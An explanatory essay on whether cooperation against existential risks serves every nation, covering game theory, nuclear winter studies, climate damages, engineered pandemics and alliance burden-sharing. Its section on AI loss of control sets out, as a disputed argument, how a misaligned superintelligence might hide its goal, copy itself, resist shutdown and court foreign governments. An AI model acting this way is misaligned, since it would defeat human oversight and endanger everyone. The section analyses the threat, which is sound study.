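# Whether cooperation on existential risk serves every nation, including the most powerful

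## What does it mean to say that all nations share an interest in survival?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and loss of control over advanced AI, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system that pursues ends of its own. Many scientists and diplomats have argued that every nation, including the most powerful, has a selfish reason to cooperate against such disasters because they would reach strong and weak countries alike. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein, is an early and famous version of this argument. It argues that "all, equally, are in peril" and that a nuclear war would be disastrous to every party.

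Even a government that cared only about its own country would want its people to survive. Since extinction would spare nobody, it seems odd that any state should need persuading to help prevent it. But the statement that all nations share an interest in survival can mean several things, some stronger than others, and only the weakest is obvious. Distinguishing these claims resolves much of the puzzle.

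In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He excluded disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation in most countries, but that some states might survive. The difference matters because a government can hope to survive a global catastrophe but not human extinction.

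National interest means what makes a state's own population and government safer and better off, leaving aside any concern for other countries. This standard is deliberately narrow, so a policy that meets it can be justified without appealing to altruism. The status quo is the present distribution of power, weapons, technology and pollution rights among states.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that all nations share an interest in survival may mean that no state gains from the catastrophe itself (shared loss). It may also mean that every state is better off if all refrain from the dangerous activity than if none does (mutual gain), or that each state does best by refraining whatever the others do (unconditional restraint). All three seem obvious when the danger is extinction, so it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

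Every nation would lose from extinction, almost by definition. It does not follow that every nation would gain from cooperating to prevent it, because governments choose between policies that carry different chances of catastrophe, and the more dangerous policy may have other attractions. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a state leads its rivals in a dangerous technology, and that it values the present situation at 0 and catastrophe at −100. If every state continues developing the technology, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the leader ends up better off by 5. Continuing is then worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9 to the leader, against 0 if every state stops. The leader would lose as much as any other state in a catastrophe, but it still prefers that every state continue. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, continuing is worth −5.5 and the leader prefers that every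 state stop. The break-even point is just under 5%.

Even when two states would both gain from mutual restraint, it may not be in either's interest to hold back regardless of what the other does. Suppose two equal rivals have the same values, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each programme that runs adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a state that runs a programme alone gains 5 and its rival loses 5, but these effects cancel if both run one. On average, each state gets 0 if both hold back and −6 if both press on, so both gain from mutual restraint. But if its rival holds back, a state gets 1.85 by pressing on, which is better than 0. If its rival presses on, it gets −6 by pressing on too, which is better than the −7.85 it would get by holding back. Both therefore press on and end at −6.

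The result depends on the size of the danger. If each programme adds 10 percentage points of danger, a state that presses on alone gets −5.5 and would rather hold back. If a rival has a programme, the state gets −14.5 by abstaining and −20 by joining in, so it abstains then too. Restraint can therefore be each state's own best choice even without a treaty, but only if the danger is large compared with the prize and the government believes the estimate.

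### What a powerful state may gain from the status quo

A powerful state may have reason to leave things as they are if it leads in a technology, holds weapons that others lack, or passes costs on to others.

An agreement to hold back a technology may require the leading country to give up more than a country that is behind, which had less to gain from carrying on. *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, an essay published by E-International Relations in late 2022, describes the United States and China trying to outmanoeuvre each other over semiconductors. It also describes governments that attach so much strategic importance to speeding up their own AI industries that shared rules become very hard to agree. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out whether the lead is worth the danger.

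Weapons that others lack give their holder both safety and leverage. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that a state that is secure because it is stronger than most others can use that strength to exploit them. If a breakdown of cooperation would do it little harm, the others have little leverage over it. They become apprehensive and arm themselves, and cooperation becomes less likely.

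Countries can share an interest in survival without sharing the costs of securing it equally. A country that burns coal keeps the cheap power and shares the warming with everyone else. A stable climate and the absence of a pandemic are global public goods, which means that no country can be excluded from them and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. A state therefore benefits from them even if it pays nothing. The harm from warming also falls unevenly, which is one reason some people deny that climate change is an existential risk. The E-International Relations essay replies that disrupted food supplies could worsen existing conflicts until they escalate into nuclear war. That would endanger every country, but the route is so long and improbable that a government that feels safe can easily discount it.

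### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way to represent these situations. The tables below use the preference orders from *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), where "anarchy" means only that no authority above states enforces their promises. Two states, A and B, each choose to hold back (cooperate) or press on (defect). Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking listed first. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own.

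In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects but have evidence for only a minor charge. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free, while the partner gets a heavy sentence. If both stay silent, they get light sentences, and if both inform, they get moderate ones.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

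Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect (the lower right cell), although both would prefer that both cooperate (the upper left). The two equal rivals in the 3-point example above are in this game.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, no one gains by defecting while the others cooperate, but each may still defect for fear that others will. A group of hunters can take a stag if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the rest go hungry.

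| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A presses on | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both defect. Each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but to defect first if it expects defection. Jervis listed reasons for doubt that can arise even when neither side has hostile intentions. The other side may misunderstand the situation or fear that a third party is unreliable, and merely voicing the suspicion makes defection more likely. Governments also cannot bind their successors. The worse it is to be the only state that held back, the less doubt it takes to make a state defect. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead.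 Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves looks like a coward, but if neither swerves, they crash.

| Chicken | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

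In Chicken, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one side presses on and the other gives way. Of the three games, this is perhaps the most awkward for anyone who argues from shared survival. Both sides rank a collision last, so each can hope the other will swerve. Their shared interest in survival requires that one of them yield, but it doesn't determine which.

In all three games, both sides gain from cooperating, but unconditional restraint fails. Oye called situations where self-interest alone produces the common benefit Harmony. His example was free trade as seen by pure economic liberals, who think openness is best for a country whatever other countries do. In the opposite case, Deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as the technological leader facing a 2% risk does. Oye wrote that conflict between Washington and Moscow was inevitable if both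 preferred an arms race to arms control.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which game two governments are playing. Jervis reprinted part of a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. Nicholson favoured building. As Jervis noted, the memorandum left out the case in which neither side built, which would have saved the money and left Britain's position unchanged. Including that case would have required Nicholson to say whether Britain preferred it to building alone. If it did, Britain faced a trust dilemma, and if it did not, a prisoner's dilemma.

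Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars have used them to explain. Oye drew a practical rule from Wagner's work, that observers of a conflict should suspect Deadlock, in which the two sides have no common interest in cooperating, before asking why they failed to act on one. The rule is relevant to existential risk because all nations would so plainly lose from a catastrophe that observers are tempted to assume they would all gain from cooperation.

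### From the hydrogen bomb to AI

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto describes the shared interest in survival more carefully than many later writings do. Written after the Bikini test had revealed how far fallout could spread, it counts the loss of everyone in London, New York and Moscow among the "minor disasters" of such a war, since the world might recover in a few centuries. The greater danger was radioactive dust from many hydrogen bombs, which the best authorities thought might quite possibly end the human race. The manifesto therefore presents the destruction of every nation as a possibility rather than a certainty. It also argues that nations would gain by avoiding war, and urges governments to admit that a world war could not further their purposes.

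The Russell-Einstein Manifesto treated restraint as conditional. It argued that a peacetime ban on hydrogen bombs would collapse once war broke out, because a side that built them while the other did not would inevitably win. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though the manifesto does not use the term. For peacetime it described something closer to a trust dilemma, in which abolition would reduce the fear of sudden attack "if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely". It welcomed such an agreement only as a first step. Its remedy was to give up war itself, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". According to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, the text led directly to a 1957 conference of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which grew into a lasting transnational organisation.

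The next important version came from a commission led by Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* (1982) reported that its 17 members included the former American secretary of state Cyrus Vance and Georgi Arbatov of the Soviet Central Committee. The members agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and that talk of a limited one was dangerous. They called their principle common security. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) explains that no country can obtain lasting security by deciding alone about its own forces, because its safety also depends on how its adversaries react.

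The Palme Commission improved on a bare appeal to survival by explaining why arms fail to make states safe even when no bombs fall, which gave a reason to believe in mutual gain. Its explanation is what Jervis and other scholars call the security dilemma: many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. This argument is strongest for rivals who can each respond to the other's build-up. A state far enough ahead to ignore the response has less reason to accept the argument. The commission's influence is uncertain. ITUC's *Common Security 2022* (2022), a campaign statement from the international trade union confederation, credits the commission's report with helping to inspire Gorbachev and Reagan to negotiate an end to the Cold War, but the campaign was promoting a successor to that report.

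Writers on AI have adopted the same reasoning. The E-International Relations essay warns that a strong AI system whose preferences diverge from human interests could cause extinction, and concludes that the leading countries should invest heavily in a shared framework of regulation. The warning supports shared loss, but the conclusion depends on at least mutual gain. That requires a leading country to prefer general restraint to a general race, and the essay does not show that it would.

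Others would replace national interest as the standard. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argued that security policy should aim to protect humankind rather than the nation, and that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make those threats worse. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* similarly holds that states now depend on one another for survival, which calls into question whether national security should come first. A government that accepted either argument would need no proof that cooperation served its national interest. Most governments have accepted neither, so it still matters whether cooperation serves each nation's interest.

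### Three accounts of the national interest

Scholars of international relations disagree about where a state's interests come from. Realists argue that under anarchy each state must see to its own survival. Hans Morgenthau, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, held that leaders think and act "in terms of interest defined as power". Realists therefore watch relative gains, meaning how much a state gains from an agreement compared with its rivals. One realist, E. H. Carr, suspected that privileged groups invoke a harmony of interests to keep their position. Liberals look inside the state. *Taking Preferences Seriously* (Moravcsik 1997) argues that a state's preferences come from groups in its society, and that every government represents some of them more fully than others. A policy may therefore suit an arms industry or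 a ruling circle while it endangers the population. A related school, neoliberal institutionalism, expects states to cooperate for absolute gains where institutions can punish cheating. Constructivists such as Finnemore (1996), in *National interests in international society*, argue that states learn what they want from meanings and values shared among states. Jenny, a doctoral student in the field, gives the example of colonies in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The great powers of the nineteenth century often counted colonies as integral to their national interest, but few states would defend them in those terms today. On the constructivist account, the rankings in the tables above are not fixed, and a government could come to value the survival of other peoples for its own sake.

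## Would a global catastrophe hurt powerful states as much as weak ones?

Powerful states have usually come through disasters better than weaker ones. They have money to buy what runs short, and some have oceans between them and their enemies or weapons that deter attack. How much these advantages would help in a global catastrophe depends greatly on the kind of catastrophe.

### Nuclear war

The most likely targets in a nuclear war are in nuclear-armed countries and their allies. A poor country in the southern hemisphere might not be bombed, but whether it would escape the war's effects depends on soot, which climate modellers call black carbon.

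Cities hold a lot of fuel. If many burn at once, separate fires can merge into firestorms, and the rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can last for years, because sunlight heats the particles and lifts them higher. Winds spread the soot around the world, where it blocks sunlight, cooling the ground and reducing rainfall.

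In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, modelled how this process would affect the food supply. Their worst case would bring 5 billion people to the brink of death, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. The team tested six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. The five smaller amounts came from wars between India and Pakistan, with 100 to 500 weapons exploding over cities. The largest came from 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, used against the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. A climate model calculated the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and crop and fishery models used those changes to estimate food production in calories. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food and would eat their stores in the first year, so survival depended on what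 each country could produce in the second.

In the smallest simulated war, world production of calories from the main crops fell by an average of 7% over five years, a larger drop than any since the United Nations began keeping records in 1961. In the largest, it fell by about 90%. The bombs in that war killed 360 million people, but more than 5 billion, out of a population of 6.7 billion, had no food by the end of the second year.

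The table shows the team's estimates of how much the food available in each country would change in the second year, compared with 2010. The estimates include only the effect of soot on the climate, not blast damage, radiation or wrecked infrastructure. They also assume people eat half of the crops that would otherwise feed livestock, which is why several countries have more food after a small war than before it.

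| Soot (million tonnes) | 5 | 27 | 47 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +70.8% | −32.7% | −78.9% | −99.1% |
| Russia | +25.3% | −80.6% | −88.7% | −99.0% |
| China | −2.1% | −59.8% | −81.5% | −99.6% |
| United Kingdom | +30.7% | −27.0% | −72.1% | −94.4% |
| France | +58.8% | +28.2% | +10.8% | −99.0% |
| India | −1.4% | +2.7% | −17.8% | −65.0% |
| Pakistan | −1.4% | +21.6% | −16.0% | −83.6% |

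In the 47-million-tonne column, India and Pakistan fight the war but lose less than a fifth of their food to the changed climate, while the United States, Russia and China, which take no part, lose roughly four-fifths or more. The difference comes from latitude, not military strength. Northern farms have short growing seasons, and a few degrees of cooling can stop a crop from ripening. India and Pakistan would still suffer far more from the bombs themselves.

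The same reasoning applies to a country that attacks and suffers no retaliation, an idea some scientists call "self-assured destruction". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued in the 1980s that smoke from burning Communist cities could threaten America's survival even if few Soviet missiles got through. As a rough guide to the scale, the estimates above suggest that 500 weapons used on South Asian cities would deprive the United States of most of its food. But a first strike aimed at missile silos and submarine bases would burn fewer cities, so the argument is weaker against the kind of attack military planners are most likely to consider.

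The countries that do best are mostly remote. With trade stopped, wheat supplies almost half of Australia's calories, and in the model its wheat harvests rise or fall only slightly. New Zealand also suffers relatively little. Boyd and Wilson, who study islands as refuges, reached a similar result using a different method. The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) lists their five best-placed island countries as Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Two of those are small developing states. None of the five would be comfortable, though. Boyd and Wilson treat the loss of trade as a threat in itself, and Xia's team expected hungry people from Asia and elsewhere to head for Australia and New Zealand. According to a University of Otago press release, the researchers knew of no New Zealand plan for such a catastrophe,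 nor of any priorities for rationing.

Wealth helps a country buy food only if another country will sell it. Xia's team calculated that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could grow enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared equally. They thought equal sharing unlikely. Russia and the United States are major exporters, and if they kept their harvests at home, import-dependent countries in Africa and the Middle East would be among the worst hit. Money might matter more for adaptation, which the team left out. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* discusses moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed and building greenhouses. A rich country could probably do these things sooner than a poor one, if its industry still worked.

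### The dispute over soot

All of these figures assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere, and some modellers doubt that much of it would. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulates a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. Reisner and colleagues worked at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Earlier groups had studied the same war, but Reisner's group also modelled the fires. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. Cooling was slight and no longer statistically significant after five years, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

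They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and got results similar to those of earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what high-altitude soot would do to the climate. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, attributes their disagreement to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

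A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), suggests that the global effect depends on how much fuel burns. It simulates the same hundred-bomb war with different amounts of fuel. With 10 kilograms burned per square metre, the soot soon washed out and had no effect on the average global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires comparable to past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

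Both these studies concern a small war between India and Pakistan, and they are much less reassuring about a war between the United States and Russia. When the magazine Eos asked Reisner about a study of the larger war, he said its authors were "assuming the worst, worst-case scenario", but he also called the effect on climate an unresolved issue.

Ross thinks much of the split comes from where the scientists work. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an ambitious nuclear posture, have generally played them down. He is critical of the laboratories and complains that they do not collaborate with outside researchers. This may be a good reason to want independent checks on their work, but it is weak evidence about how high smoke rises. Ross also grants that criticism of the civilian scientists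 is often fair.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the competing estimates. It found the most uncertainty in the first and last steps, how cities burn and how people and markets respond, and noted that errors accumulate from one step to the next. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest war, and it advised future modellers to mix urban with non-urban targets. Both changes would tend to reduce the soot. However, the review's remit excluded radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

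Some harm would reach distant countries even if the sceptics are right. The National Academies warned that a limited nuclear exchange could still disrupt trade and finance everywhere. A wrecked port can put people out of work in countries that depend on it, and lost harvests in one region can raise food prices in others. Damage to the ozone layer would also let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations, including one of a small India-Pakistan war, to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. But a great power could expect to survive these harms.

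A cautious government would not need to wait for the dispute over nuclear winter to end, because even a one-in-four chance of losing most of its harvest should outweigh almost anything it could hope to win in a large nuclear war. But a government that would rather not believe in nuclear winter can cite the uncertainty as a reason to dismiss the risk.

### Climate change

Climate change is slower, and its harms are spread much less evenly. In *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) compared economic growth in warmer and cooler years within each of 166 countries between 1960 and 2010. Productivity peaked at an average annual temperature of about 13 °C, which implies that warming helps colder countries and hurts hotter ones. They estimated that if emissions went unchecked, average world income in 2100 would be about 23% lower than without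 warming. About 77% of countries would be poorer, and the rest would be richer.

Ricke and colleagues (2018), in *Country-level Social Cost of Carbon*, used damage estimates of this kind to calculate how much harm one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to each country. India had the highest figure, at about $86 a tonne. The United States was second at $48, and China was at about $24. Russia, Canada and northern Europe had negative figures, meaning that they gained. These are dollar totals, so a large economy has a large figure partly because it has more to lose. Still, they make it hard to argue that warming is a problem only for weak countries. They don't show whether a country with a large figure would benefit from cutting emissions alone.

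Newer work casts doubt on those gains. Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Change*, measured how far temperatures strayed from each country's historical norm rather than from a single best temperature. By that measure, countries lose from warming whether they are hot or cold, rich or poor. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, used global temperature, which they found to be more closely tied to extreme weather than local temperature is. They estimated that 1 °C of global warming lowers world output by about 12%, several times more than earlier studies suggested.

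These estimates are all uncertain. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) tested 800 plausible versions of the statistical model in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* and found that the data were not enough to distinguish between many of them. When warming affected the growth rate, so that its effects compounded, the best-performing models allowed for anything from an 84% loss of world output by 2100 to a 359% gain. Losses centred on 1–3% when warming affected only the level of output.

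Nobody can be sure whether warming would help or hurt Russia overall. Even under the more pessimistic estimates, countries survive with smaller economies. A government that expects less damage than most may still care about the problem, but it has less at stake than Bangladesh does.

### Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria

In an ordinary epidemic, wealth and borders give people some protection. Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines, and New Zealand kept the virus almost entirely out until most adults had had a chance to be vaccinated. Both advantages depended on having enough time to buy vaccines while border controls delayed the disease.

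Someone who designed a pathogen to kill could try to leave states little time to respond. A virus that spread for weeks before causing symptoms would cross most borders before anyone thought of closing them. An attacker could also release it in several airports at once, or alter it so that existing vaccines failed. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) distinguishes a "stealth" pandemic, which infects much of the population before doctors notice it, from a "wildfire" pandemic, which is obvious at once but spreads so fast and kills so many that essential workers stop coming to work. The wildfire kind would particularly threaten rich cities, which depend on many people to run the power, water and food supply.

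Countries would still have some protection. Good respirators work against nearly any airborne germ, so a country can stockpile them before it knows which one it will face. Islands would also keep part of their advantage if they closed their borders in time. A University of Otago press release on island refuges from extreme pandemics suggests that New Zealand plan jointly with other islands likely to survive, such as Australia. A virus that spreads undetected could defeat that plan by arriving before the borders close. The attacker's own country would be in much the same position as others unless it had secretly vaccinated its people, which would be hard to do on a large scale.

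Mirror bacteria could be worse. Many of the molecules of life, including proteins and DNA, can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and every known organism uses the same hand for each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and 37 colleagues, 2024) warned that it might escape much of the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by molecular shape. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, many other predators might be unable to digest it, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. According to the paper, it might cause lethal infections in humans, other animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with little to stop it.

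Closing airports would be of limited use against a mirror bacterium that could grow in soil and seawater. Some drugs might treat individual patients, but no country could treat all its forests and farmland with them. If these fears are right, even a remote island would not be safe, and the country whose laboratory made the organism would probably suffer first. The warning carries unusual weight because several of the scientists who issued it had hoped to create mirror life. But nobody has yet built a mirror bacterium, which the scientists thought was at least a decade away, so their case rests on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria.

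### Loss of control over AI

The owner of a nuclear weapon decides where it lands, but people who fear loss of control over AI think an AI's owner may not be able to decide whom it harms. They worry mainly about superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers in racing to build it: a country might lose the race; the race might start a war, as arms races have before; or the winner might be unable to control the superintelligence.

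The argument for the last danger begins with training, in which developers reward an AI system for behaving as they want. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, and developers largely cannot tell which one they have instilled, so the system might act differently after training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and a system cannot achieve its goal if people switch it off. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to hide that goal, gather resources and prevent a shutdown. It could copy itself across the internet, or persuade people to keep it running. It could cause a catastrophe simply by taking resources that humans need, even if it hated no one.

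This argument applies regardless of which country built the AI system. If a Chinese company lost control of one, China would be no better protected than the United States, and the same would hold for the United States if an American company did. Leading in AI development doesn't protect a country and may expose it to the danger first. Rendall and colleagues add that such a system could offer itself to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world, so the developer might not be able to contain it even by destroying its own data centres.

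This conclusion depends on several assumptions, all of them disputed. Superintelligence has to be possible, and it has to arrive before anyone can reliably control it. Its developers have to miss or ignore the warning signs. Its goals have to conflict with human survival. Some philosophers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to see what is right, but Rendall and colleagues reply that it might see this and still not act on it. The system also has to be strong enough to defeat every government. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses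 none.

The assumption about the AI system's strength matters most for comparing countries, because they all face the same end only if nobody can stop the system. An escaped system that fell short of superintelligence might do great damage before people stopped it, and the harm would then vary from place to place. Advanced economies might even suffer most, because they have put more of their vital services online.

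Misuse of AI is different because the system does what its owner wants. A state might use AI to find an enemy's missile submarines or build a missile shield that worked. This could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all other states. Its rivals could lose their independence while its own people were safer than ever. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon expects countermeasures to frustrate such plans, and that others expect spies to erode any lead. They also think a rival might risk nuclear war to stop a country from getting that far ahead. The leader would therefore still be in some danger, but the danger would come from other people's fear, which it might hope to manage. Powerful states would have no such hope if the misuse came from a terrorist who used AI to design a virus.

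Better methods of control therefore reduce the danger that all countries share, but they also make it more likely that the winner of a race could use the technology against everyone else. This can make racing look more attractive to the leader and more frightening to the rest.

### Equal and unequal exposure

Extinction would destroy powerful and weak states alike, but a catastrophe that some states survived would hurt some more than others, and the powerful would not always fare better. In a large nuclear war, the United States and Russia could lose nearly everything while Australia kept functioning. Global warming may favour Russia and Canada, if it favours any state. Misuse of AI is the clearest case in which the strongest state's power might protect it.

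Not all existential risks would hurt powerful and weak states equally. A permanent global tyranny would meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk without killing everyone, and the tyrant's own circle might be very happy with it.

A state that expects to survive a catastrophe has less reason to cooperate. In the invented example from earlier, the leading state had 5 to gain and 100 to lose, and it preferred a general halt once the chance of catastrophe passed about 5%. If it instead expects to survive with damage, at a loss of 30, it prefers a halt only when that chance is above about 14%. If it thinks it has an even chance of surviving, its average loss is 65 and the threshold is about 7%.

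A government may wrongly expect a bunker or a food reserve to protect it, but it will bargain according to what it believes. Although building shelters is sensible, it can make a government less willing to give something up to prevent the disaster. Suppose two governments agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and stand to gain the same amount from continuing the risky activity, but only one expects to survive a catastrophe. Only the other would want everyone to stop.

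## When does it pay one powerful state to protect everyone?

A powerful state can sometimes protect the whole world without an agreement. If a danger threatens its own people badly enough, and removing it is cheap enough, the state gains by paying the full cost itself, even though every other country benefits for free.

### The rule for acting alone

Suppose that removing a danger would benefit the world by B, that one state's share of that benefit is a, and that removing it costs c. The state gains by paying the full cost if aB is greater than c. The world gains if B is greater than c, which is an easier condition to meet.

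A state that gets a quarter of a benefit worth 100 would pay up to 25 for it alone. If protection costs 20, the state comes out 5 ahead and other countries get 75 for free. If protection costs 30, the state would lose 5 by acting alone, so it does nothing and the world misses a net gain of 70.

A second state with a quarter share changes the problem, because the two could split the bill. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick teaching notes, works through this case. At a cost of 30, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains 10 if they split the bill but would rather pay nothing and let the other pay alone, at a loss of 5. At a cost of 20, the game becomes Chicken. Either state would pay alone if it had to, for a gain of 5, but it would gain 25 if the other paid instead. One of them will probably pay in the end, though both may waste time waiting.

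The benefit in this rule is an average over possible outcomes, so a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a large payment. The share depends on who would suffer, which varies a lot from one catastrophe to another, as the last section showed.

### Why large states carry small ones

Most kinds of protection can be bought in different amounts, so a state has to decide how much to buy. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) analyses what happens when allies decide separately. Its example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, facing the same enemy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Big Atlantis would buy ten divisions if it stood alone and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once they are allies, each division defends both. Big Atlantis still thinks ten divisions are worth the money and an eleventh is not, so it stops when the total reaches ten. Little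 Atlantis then has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none.

The larger country therefore pays a larger share of the cost than it gets of the benefit. The alliance also has too little defence. An eleventh division might be worth 90% of its price to Big Atlantis and 40% to Little Atlantis. Neither will buy it alone, even though it is worth 130% of its price to the two together.

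In practice the small country usually pays something. Free protection works like extra income, and a country may spend part of that income on more defence, or all of it in an all-out war. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength was growing.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 1964 figures for 14 of NATO's 15 members, leaving out Iceland, which has no armed forces. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. This was statistically significant, but it covers only one alliance in one year, and there were exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest share, 7.7%,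 because it was fighting to keep its colonies. Olson and Zeckhauser treated such spending as a private benefit that happened to add to the alliance's strength. Some American spending could be seen the same way, since the United States had commitments in Asia as well as Europe.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a large ally's size was more often a handicap than an advantage in bargaining with small allies over their contributions. Its threats to withdraw its own contribution are hard to believe because it would hurt itself most by doing so, and it has little to win because even a small country's full contribution is small. Decades later, Zeckhauser allowed that the biggest member could put some pressure on its partners, but he held to the central finding that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect.

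The theory gives some support to the idea that powerful states have a selfish reason to protect everyone. It also predicts that they will resent doing it and will provide only as much protection as suits them.

### Whose effort counts

How much protection one state can buy depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the possibilities in 1983, and Scott Barrett later applied them to global dangers. In a best-shot problem, the single most successful effort protects everyone. Hirshleifer's example was a city ringed with anti-missile batteries, only one of which needs to hit the incoming missile. In a weakest-link problem, the smallest effort determines the result. He imagined a round island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Other problems, such as pollution,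 fall in between because the efforts add up. The rule for acting alone applies most simply to best-shot problems. In the other two cases, a state may be unable to solve the problem alone even if it is willing to pay the full cost.

### Asteroids

A country that can knock an asteroid off course protects every other country in the asteroid's path. In September 2022, NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft of a little under 600 kilograms into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The impact shortened that by about 32 minutes, well over the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

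Under the rule, it would clearly pay the United States to stop an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, even though the country has only about 4% of the world's people. If the asteroid had a 1% chance of hitting, about 3.4 million Americans would die on average. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, so stopping the asteroid would be worth about $34 trillion to the United States alone. That would justify a mission costing ten thousand times as much as DART.

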